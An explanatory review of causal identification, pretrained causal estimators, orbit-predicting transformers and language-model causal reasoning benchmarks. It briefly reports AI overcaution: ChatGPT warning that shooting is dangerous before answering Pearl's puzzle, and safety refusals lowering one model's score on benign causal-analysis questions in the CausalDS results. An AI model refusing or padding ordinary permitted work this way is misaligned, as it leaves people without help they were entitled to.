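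A network can still represent its uncertainty accurately. When Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on an effect with an unobserved confounder, its predictions were widely spread, and its intervals contained the actual outcomes about as often as they should. This is an advantage over a method that returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty. But the test worlds came from the same kind of simulator as the training worlds. If hidden confounding is stronger in real hospitals than in the simulator, the intervals may be too narrow, and observational data can't reveal this. Robertson and colleagues say that Do-PFN's performance depends critically on how well its simulated worlds capture real ones, and that the relation between its uncertainty and the formal limits of identifiability needs more work.

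In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) use a simulator that covers all structural causal models with discrete observed variables. They prove that the ideal network gives nonzero probability to the same range of answers that the data allow. A user who relies only on the ends of this range therefore depends much less on the prior, but the probabilities inside it still come from the simulator.

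*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Estimation* shows that even when the effect is identifiable, the prior can leave existing networks with a bias from confounding that more data don't remove. It proposes a correction to apply after training. The persistent bias is compatible with the theorem of Balazadeh and colleagues, which allows exceptions that the simulator produces with probability zero. A real dataset might be one of these exceptions, or might come from a world that the simulator can't produce at all.

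A simulator that covers a wider range of worlds is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include worlds that fit the same data and have different causal effects. Balazadeh and colleagues recommend excluding unidentifiable cases first and then making the range as wide as possible. This is sensible if the user has good reason to believe ignorability holds. If not, CausalPFN's narrow intervals are a poor guide to how wrong its estimates might be. *CDFM* (2026), which describes a pretrained network for finding causal diagrams, makes the general point that the role of such a model is to learn across many kinds of assumptions, "not to remove assumptions".

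### Assumptions about noise, and experiments

Some assumptions concern the form of the equations instead of the arrows. The best-known example is the linear non-Gaussian model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. If there are no hidden common causes, this is enough to determine which way the arrows point.

Suppose X and N are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. Subtracting X from Y leaves the noise N, which is independent of X. If we instead treat Y as the cause, the best linear prediction of X is Y/2. The remainder, X − Y/2, is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Because the remainder depends on Y, it can't be independent noise, which rules out the reversed model. If X and N had Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, the remainder would be independent of Y and both directions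 would fit equally well. *FADO* therefore uses linear non-Gaussian worlds as its identifiable case and linear Gaussian worlds as its unidentifiable one.

A related assumption allows curved relationships but still requires the noise to be added at the end. All of Do-PFN's simulated worlds have this form. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN performs well with a hidden confounder because the causal structure leaves subtle traces in the data. The form of the noise is a plausible source of these traces. If so, the advantage may disappear on real data that lack this form. The diet table, with its two yes/no variables and unrestricted equations, contains no such traces.

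Researchers who run a randomised experiment don't have to make assumptions about how treatment was chosen, because they control it. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug in the example of the 1,000 patients, about half of the mild cases and half of the severe cases will take it. Nothing about the patients, including severity and anything unrecorded, can influence the choice. The raw comparison then gives 40 against 50 per cent, up to chance variation, even if no one knows that severity matters. Robertson and colleagues call such trials the widely accepted gold standard, but note that they can be expensive, unethical or impossible.

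Sometimes researchers can randomise only an encouragement. They might send free vegetables to households chosen by lot, knowing that some won't eat them and that others would have bought vegetables anyway. The lottery is an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects blood pressure only through diet and shares no hidden causes with either. In general, the lottery narrows the effect of diet to a range, and the instrumental-variable diagram is one of the four in Xia and colleagues' experiments for which the effect is unidentifiable. Assuming that the effect is linear and the same for everyone reduces the range to a single number. If the free vegetables raise the share of people who eat many vegetables by 20 percentage points and lower average blood pressure by 1 mmHg, then eating many vegetables must lower it by 1/0.2 = 5 mmHg.

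## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the force law

Records of diet and blood pressure don't determine the effect of changing a diet. The paths of the planets determine a good deal more. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that they are ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the planet and the sun,

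F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also explains things that the ellipses don't, such as the tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has made the same step.

The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) and were rounded to 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million weights was trained to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the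 error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### Filling in from a few examples

A network can predict planetary positions accurately without having learned Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses give the same positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested the network's inductive bias by giving it a new task and very little data, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A physicist who knows the force on a planet at one point would use 1/r² to calculate the force at other points, and a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to do the same.

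To apply the probe to the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of many games, then gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a network (trained it further) on 100 labelled examples, recorded its labels for other sequences of moves, and repeated this for 100 sets of labels. Because the labels are random, a new board has no correct label. But different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give them the same label. It should also often label different boards differently, unlike a network that always outputs 0.

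The Othello networks chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time but did poorly on the probe. They tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, and predicting a legal move requires no finer distinction. They had still learned something about the board. After further training to predict which colour had more pieces, the transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that had not been trained on games.

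For the orbits, the labels were random linear functions of the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network's predictions were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

### Five samples, five formulas

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the force itself. They first used the planets of our own solar system, with the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test, they used 10,000 systems with one planet each. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits, to the network's predictions in five random samples:

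| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to forces from a simple method, which predicted each force from the two most similar true states. The search for formulas is therefore not at fault.

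Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table does not support so strong a conclusion, because the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions, so the search picks up accidental features of each sample. The second formula is hardly a law, because if m₁ is in solar masses, it gives 0.5403 for every simulated planet, all of which have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass.

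Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all large language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the force at 10 of them, and asked for the other values without mentioning that they were forces. In the published example, the value at (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.0000291. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can multiply this by the ratio of the squared distances from the origin, 728/657, to get 0.0000323 at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66).

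Most of the models' predictions were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if prompted, so their failure was in not recognizing that it applied. The test was small, and newer models have surpassed these three. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question was whether AI had yet progressed from prediction to a model of the world, not whether it could.

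### What the orbits determine

The orbits determine that acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, although some of what the network failed to output is not in the data. The acceleration in a circular orbit is 4π²r/T², where r is the radius and T is the period. A planet at 4 AU from a star like the sun takes 8 years to complete an orbit, so its acceleration is 2.5 AU per year squared. The Earth's is 39.5, which is 16 times as much at a quarter of the distance.

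The force on a planet is its mass times its acceleration, but two planets whose masses differ by a factor of 10,000 follow practically the same orbit around the same star. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on anything else in the data. The force on a new planet is therefore unidentifiable from its orbit, like the effect of the diet. No network could learn from these data that planets attract each other, either.

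The force tests mostly avoid this problem. In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces for each test system, which is enough to work out G·m₁·m₂.

They repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, recorded relative to their common centre of mass. The ratio of the bodies' distances from that centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the period gives the sum of their masses, so a long enough record determines the force in principle. The fitted formula was m₁/exp(r), which is the clearest evidence that the network failed to learn a force law even when the data were sufficient to identify it.

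### What fine-tuning can erase

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had already done part of the computation from positions to force.

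Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the information about speed and distance in the deeper layers. They attribute this to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the solar-system test, but Vafa and colleagues say they drew the star masses in the larger test from the same wide range as in training.

A correlation of 0.91 is also too weak to establish an inverse-square law. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2 AU, even a straight line that falls with distance has a correlation of 0.96 with 1/r². The best formula Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe is 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines. Their simplest candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance. So the network held information closely related to the force, but it's unclear whether that information included the inverse-square law.

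A successful probe also doesn't establish that the network uses the force to predict orbits. Researchers can test this by altering the relevant numbers inside the network and checking whether its predictions change accordingly. IAIFI, an institute for physics and AI, describes a study that included causal tests on transformers trained on oscillators, which follow a simpler equation than planets. The study found that the transformers compute the motion with the matrix exponential, which physicists also use for this purpose.

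The objection to Vafa and colleagues' test is valid but limited. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) makes a similar point about video generators, that a model that produces a wrong video may still have learned the law. But people often fine-tune pretrained networks to use them, and knowledge lost during fine-tuning is of little use to them.

### Kepler's method and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to rounding positions into bins. The network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn which bins are neighbours. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to compute distances, let alone 1/r².

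Rounding also hides the acceleration. In a week, the sun's pull moves the Earth about 0.0145 AU away from where a straight line through its last two positions would put it, which is about the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). For Saturn, the shift is about 1/90 of a bin, so it can be detected only over a much longer stretch of the orbit.

Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer unrounded positions. They added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions it could see, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape and direction of the ellipse:

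| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long window, then, the network seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only two positions it computes something very close to Newton's force. The reason is that, for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

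The two positions are already in the input, so the acceleration is all that the network has to work out.

This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can learn the inverse-square law. However, the researchers who set the window to two positions already knew that Newton's equation needs no more. The network with the long window used Kepler's method and predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing by prediction error would have kept it. The task was also simpler than the original, since every star had the same mass and the planets' masses played no part. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, but its designers had built in his laws of motion.

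Kepler's and Newton's methods give different answers when the system changes. If the star suddenly lost a third of its mass, a planet would leave its old ellipse, and a network that kept extending the ellipse would be wrong. Wang and Priye (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, warn that learned models may keep applying the law from training to questions about a changed law. They build general physical rules into a model and let it learn the remaining details. When the model had no specification of how a new parameter enters the equations, its errors were at least 7 times larger than on familiar data, but versions given that specification succeeded.

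### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks had nearly the same held-out accuracy but differed much more on stress tests, such as medical images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

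One of their illustrations is a model of an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people a patient infects per day and D is the length of the illness in days. The rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.3 and D = 5. Yet the first epidemic eventually infects about 80 per cent of the population and the second about 58 per cent, so the early case counts can't determine how far an epidemic will spread. In other cases, the data do determine the unknown quantity, such as the acceleration of the planets, but a network can predict well enough without learning it.

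Musat and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found that when several internal mechanisms can solve a task, the random starting weights determine which one develops. A preference for simple functions may narrow the possible mechanisms without leaving only one.

A system can also score well with a poor model of the dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that control simulated machines using a learned model of how the machine moves. For one system trained on 30 tasks, the reward on a task did not correlate significantly with how accurately the model predicted 30 steps ahead. They also removed the parts of such a system that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the learned dynamics alone. The versions trained on images then did much worse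 on two simple balancing tasks, so the other parts had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics.

Reizinger and colleagues argue that language models with equal test loss can differ in how well they learn a task from examples in the prompt and in how they continue prompts unlike any in training, as with the strings of a's and b's. If such unfamiliar prompts make up one text in a million and a model's loss is 10 bits higher on each, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per text.

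The third difference is in fine-tuning, and it can arise even between networks that compute the same function. Suppose the output is w·v·x. Weights of w = 1 and v = 1 give the same outputs as w = 10 and v = 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent changes w·v in proportion to w² + v², which is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. The same new example therefore changes the second network's output about 50 times as much. An inductive bias probe would detect this difference even though the networks' original predictions are identical.

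One response is to change the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a second task to next-token prediction, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This pushes the internal state towards a compact summary of everything in the past that matters for the future. The method needs no extra data, because it only changes which network training selects among those that predict the next token equally well.

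## Language models that read about causes

A language model learns from text, much of which is about causes, whereas a network that predicts orbits learns from positions alone. Judea Pearl has revised one of his best-known claims about AI because of this difference.

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie wrote that AI programs worked only at the lowest level of the causal hierarchy, where they fit functions to data, and so could not correctly answer questions about interventions. By 2023, ChatGPT was answering some of them. That year, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie asked Pearl whether his assessment had changed. Pearl replied that he had to "reconsider" his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he hadn't allowed for training text that itself contains causal information.

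Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire, and a prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first digressed, for example by warning that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, which Pearl graded A+. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He said that anyone who posed a problem with the same structure about inoculations would have to prompt it from scratch.

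In that interview, Pearl said that the restrictions of the hierarchy "do not hold anymore" when the data is text. He put it more accurately in a more recent, undated podcast interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, where he said that language models respect the restrictions, because the people who wrote the text have already supplied knowledge from the higher levels.

### The premise that text breaks

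The causal hierarchy theorem applies to a learner that receives only observations of the variables in question. The earlier table of diets and blood pressures, for example, fits both a world in which 46.9 per cent of people would have high blood pressure if everyone ate many vegetables and one in which 37.5 per cent would.

Suppose that researchers in each world run a large randomised trial and publish the result. The published figure is near 47 per cent in one world and near 38 per cent in the other. A learner that reads the articles can tell the two worlds apart, even though it has never run a trial. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learner's data no longer come only from the first level.

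Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. They describe it with a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables include facts about other causal models. In the vegetable example, one such variable is the figure printed in the journal. Reading it is an ordinary observation, even though the figure is the measured result of an intervention.

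The learner still relies on the assumption that authors mostly report what they found. If the journals in both worlds printed "38 per cent", the learner would be no better off than with the table. Pearl similarly says that the authors' opinions bias the information in a language model.

### Four kinds of causal information

Text contains causal information in at least four forms:

| Kind of text | Example | Main weakness |
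|---|---|---|
| Reports of experiments | "In the trial, the new diet lowered blood pressure" | Covers only what someone has tested and published |
| Causal claims | "It gets colder as you go up a mountain because the air is thinner" | The author may be wrong |
| Records of people acting | "I restarted the router and the connection came back" | It might have come back anyway |
| Instructions for causal analysis | A textbook chapter on front-door adjustment | Works only with a correct causal diagram |

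Reading a causal claim can save a learner the work of inferring it from data. Zečević and colleagues point out that one could discover that altitude affects temperature by applying the linear non-Gaussian method described earlier to measurements from many places, or one could read it on Wikipedia. One common training collection included more than 6 gigabytes of Wikipedia text. They also discuss well-known data showing that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. The data are consistent with both the explanation that chocolate produces laureates and the explanation that national wealth accounts for both. People reject the first explanation because of what they know about chocolate, and a language model can learn the same thing from what they write.

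A language model can learn false causal claims from its training text in the same way it learns true ones. In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu and colleagues studied models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each causal claim appeared in it. The models were good at recognising the causal relations that appeared often. Frequency is a reasonable guide to truth for altitude and temperature, but a poor one for popular myths, which are repeated often even though they are false.

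Instructions for causal analysis, unlike the other three kinds, aren't about any particular cause. A reader who has learned front-door adjustment can apply it to variables that nobody has written about.

### Parrots, reference books and students

Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot be causal". On their account, a model that answers a causal question correctly is reciting a fact from its training text, like a parrot, and only learning from the measurements themselves would count as understanding. They argue that even if language models are universal approximators in Cybenko's sense, making them causal wouldn't necessarily be easy, because they would still need unlimited data containing the right causal facts. In their experiments, the models of the time were weak even at reciting causal facts.

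Kıcıman and colleagues took a more optimistic view in the same year. According to Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, they found that language models produced correct causal arguments about 97 per cent of the time on basic tasks and 86 per cent on harder ones about events. Kıcıman wants to use the models as a source of domain knowledge, for instance to help an analyst design a study, and says that this has halved the time the design takes. But a model that only recites the right confounders is still useful to an analyst, and a high score on familiar facts doesn't show whether the model can do more than recite.

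The parrot argument is strongest for causal facts that no text contains, and much weaker for methods. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that someone could in principle become a scientist just by reading a textbook about past experiments. Suppose the text describes experts who change each variable of a system in turn, note what happens, and then use the results to reach a goal. A learner can copy the routine of changing each variable in turn without knowing anything about a new system. This gives it experimental data, so the hierarchy theorem's limit on learning from observational data alone no longer applies. The learner still has to use the results as the experts did.

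Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to find causes by experiment without running experiments during training. They used agents that learned by imitation and Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a prompt with a few examples of experiments and explanations of them, Chinchilla could apply the same strategy to new cases. So a model can learn from text how to find a cause that the text doesn't mention, but it has to be able to intervene in the new case.

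Identification arguments are learnable because whether a diagram determines an effect, and by what formula, is a mathematical question that a computer program can answer. Enough worked examples determine the rule, as the four rows of its truth table determine XOR. Whether a network learns the rule therefore depends on the number of examples and on training, and the hierarchy theorem does not apply.

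### Three abilities behind a correct answer

A language model can use very different abilities to answer a causal question correctly. If someone asks whether eating vegetables lowers blood pressure, the model can recall a fact. If the question comes with the earlier table of diet, sodium and blood pressure and its causal diagram, the model can work out the answer through a valid identification argument, in this case front-door adjustment.

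If the model receives only the table of diet and blood pressure, with the columns renamed X and Y, the data don't justify a confident single estimate of the effect, even if that estimate happens to be correct. The best output is the range of possible effects or a request for an experiment.

Many tests of causal reasoning don't distinguish it from recall. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) surveyed 39 datasets and tasks and found that a significant proportion of them test only for "causal parrots", models that repeat causal facts from their training data. A study of causal reasoning about stories, by Lipton, Wilder and others, found that leading models often assumed that earlier events cause later ones, or relied on memorised knowledge and ignored the story. Rewording the task made their reasoning more reliable.

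### Corr2Cause and CLadder

In 2023, Jin and colleagues released two benchmarks to test reasoning rather than recall. In one of them, Corr2Cause, a model reads a list of correlations and must decide whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that exactly cancel, A and B must both be causes of C, because if C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated. The language models of the time did little better than guessing. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) used the same benchmark to test o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, and examined the steps that helped such models outperform conventional ones.

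CLadder contains about 10,000 yes/no problems covering all three levels of the hierarchy. Each problem consists of a causal diagram described in words, some probabilities and a question, such as whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. A program computes the right answer. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), some problems contradict common knowledge and others use randomly generated variables, so that recalling facts doesn't help. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that each problem supplies all the information needed to solve it. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can carry out an identification argument from assumptions it is given.

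The first models tested on CLadder scored slightly above chance, and recent ones regularly score over 90 per cent. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that this progress may have little to do with causal reasoning. They used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new problems and found shortcuts in them. In many problems about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer, even when the problem lists seven probabilities.

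A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, reached 87 per cent accuracy using superficial features of the wording and numbers. Clarke and colleagues also trained four small language models that had probably never seen CLadder. Their accuracy started between 52 and 64 per cent, and all four exceeded 94 per cent after 16,000 examples. CLadder problems have been public since 2023, so newer models may well have learned the shortcuts in training.

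Clarke and colleagues then removed the background and the causal diagram, which a valid argument needs, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This small drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a good test-taker could often guess the intended formula from the remaining numbers. If a problem gives recovery rates for treated and untreated patients at each level of severity, along with the share of patients at each level, the intended method is clearly adjustment for severity.

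A more telling test is to delete enough of the numbers that the answer cannot be calculated. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, so their answers must have depended on patterns in the problems or on what they had learned about the named variables. In one problem, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

The leading models also scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent on CounterBench, a similar but independent benchmark where guessing gives about 50. This suggests their success on CLadder doesn't carry over. However, the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, so that benchmark seems to have shortcuts too, and the models' failure there is hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues have shown that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but not that the models can't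 reason about causes.

### A story, a table and the option to abstain

Newer tests give a model raw data and let it write and run code. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a random causal model, has a language model write a story that matches the causal diagram, and simulates a table of data. Some questions have no valid answer, and the correct response to those is to abstain.

In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, and nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrumental variable, like the vegetable lottery, so in general it only narrows the effect of irrigation on erosion to a range.

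Leban and colleagues tested twelve models three times each on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200. Every model could work out the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in judging whether the diagram determined the effect. These are some of their average scores on questions that are simply right or wrong, which include the questions about whether to abstain:

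| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

The most common reasoning error was to claim that the diagram determined an effect when it didn't, usually because of an instrumental variable. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still tended to abstain on only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was the best at judging whether a question was answerable. Safety refusals affected Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam.

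The models were also overconfident about effects that the diagram did determine. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect less than 95 per cent of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was in the right place but too narrow.

These results are better evidence of identification skills than CLadder scores are, because the stories are new and the models have to recognise when no answer is available. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to explain by recall. But the story supplies the causal diagram, so someone has already provided the knowledge that the table lacks.

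### The raw-data test

In the Peterman Post interview, Pearl proposes a harder test of whether a system can act as an "automated scientist". The system would get raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, with no articles to explain it, and could choose some experiments. He thinks today's language models could not do this without access to articles on the Internet. He adds that without experiments, a model with raw data would face the same difficulty as anyone else.

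*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent studies imaginary crystals whose properties, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another according to hidden equations. The agent receives some measurements, and can change the properties of one crystal and observe the results. It then has to predict the resonance frequency of another crystal and state which properties affect which. Each task uses a new causal model, so the agent can't answer from memory.

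With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the second crystal's frequency correctly in 92 per cent of cases, but its causal diagrams scored only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and false arrows. With a mixture of observations and experiments, its diagrams scored 0.80, but it predicted correctly only 80 per cent of the time. An agent can predict well with a poor diagram because nobody intervenes on the second crystal. It needs only a formula that connects frequency with the other properties, much as Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict a planet's position.

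Agents often stopped too early. Both successful and unsuccessful agents left about half of their experiments unused. Failed runs tended to end with a theory that contradicted the agent's own data. In the four-variable task, having the smaller GPT-5-mini check its theory against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48 to 60 per cent.

In the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), all effects are linear and all noise is Gaussian, so observations alone often can't determine which way a causal arrow points. A classical algorithm that looks for independent variables, combined with a simple rule for choosing experiments, produced diagrams that scored 42.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9 per cent, slightly below the 23.6 per cent for random diagrams. The language models' diagrams had too many arrows, while the classical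 algorithm's had too few. Because random diagrams scored so well, Deb and colleagues treat these results more as a test of the benchmark than as a test of the models.

### Fifteen experiments to repair a greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents the most informative of these tests. An agent takes charge of a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, and has 15 experiments to find out what went wrong and recommend a repair. In each experiment, the agent sets any of about 25 controls to chosen values and receives data on 400 units. The names and the story are realistic, but the benchmark assigns the controls' causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide.

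The available records are often misleading too. In some of the systems, a control that would help appears to do harm. This could happen in a real greenhouse if the staff gave extra nutrients mainly to plants that were already doing badly. The plants with the most nutrients would then have the lowest yields.

Chen and colleagues accept an answer if the repair recovers at least 90 per cent of the possible improvement and the agent's explanation is mostly correct. On average over three runs, they accepted 43 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's answers, 32 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's. They also recorded how far each investigation got. These are the percentages for the first run on 54 systems:

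| Model | Tested a useful control on its own | Also tested it in the right direction | Tried a repair that works | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT-6 models usually found a useful control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the repair needed. When a system had two independent faults, no model repaired it more than 6 per cent of the time. However, agents that tried a working repair recommended it in 95 per cent of cases, so they almost always recognised success.

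Models did much better when they were told what to compare than when they had to work out which causal question to ask. In a second part of the benchmark, they could request data to answer simple questions about causal effects and probabilities. Nine of the 17 models scored at least 96 per cent with at least one way of organising the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of them, although it almost never repaired a failing system.

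Shen (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, reached a similar conclusion using tasks without meaningful variable names. Of the errors that Shen could trace to a cause, 94.4 per cent in linear systems and 84.5 per cent in nonlinear systems came from how agents designed their experiments rather than from the conclusions they drew from them. Experiments can provide the information that observational data lack, but only if the agent chooses the right ones.

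Some of the failures in *ACED* come from the way the test works. At each step, the agent sees only its last result and its own notes, although it can run code on all the data it has collected. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra its full history, the model's acceptance rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 improved by 13 points when it had 30 experiments instead of 15. Scores also vary between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43, 22 and 31 per cent in three runs on the same 54 systems.

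GPT-6 Astra repaired about 53 per cent of the systems, regardless of how well it explained them, while choosing controls and doses at random repaired about 13 per cent. The controls had random roles, so the model could not have read the answers anywhere. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only recite causal facts. It is weaker evidence of sophisticated causal reasoning, because a short program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them repaired about 51 per cent.

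Whether GPT-6 Astra passes Pearl's test depends on what "without access to the Internet articles" means. The model was given no articles about the system, but it had learned from text what an experiment is and how to analyse one. A strict version of the test would require a model that had never read about experiments, and few human scientists could pass that version either.

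## Agents trained by imitation or reward

Unlike a network that predicts orbits, an agent changes its later inputs through its actions, so those inputs can stop matching the training distribution as soon as the agent takes control.

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation. Researchers record what an expert observes and does, then train a network to predict the expert's action from the observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a network more information can make it a worse agent. In the paper's example, a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on its view of the road, and it drives well.

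Such a rule can predict recorded data very accurately. Suppose the driver makes 1,000 decisions and brakes for ten pedestrians, each time for ten decisions in a row, and the light shows the previous decision. "Brake if the light is on" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it predicts 98 per cent of the decisions correctly. But a car that starts with the light off and follows this rule never brakes.

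The light helps predict what the human expert will do, especially if the network sometimes fails to detect pedestrians. It stops helping when the network drives, because the network's previous decision then controls the light. De Haan and colleagues explain this in causal terms. Ordinary training estimates what the expert does when the light happens to be on, but driving requires an estimate of what the expert would do if someone switched the light on.

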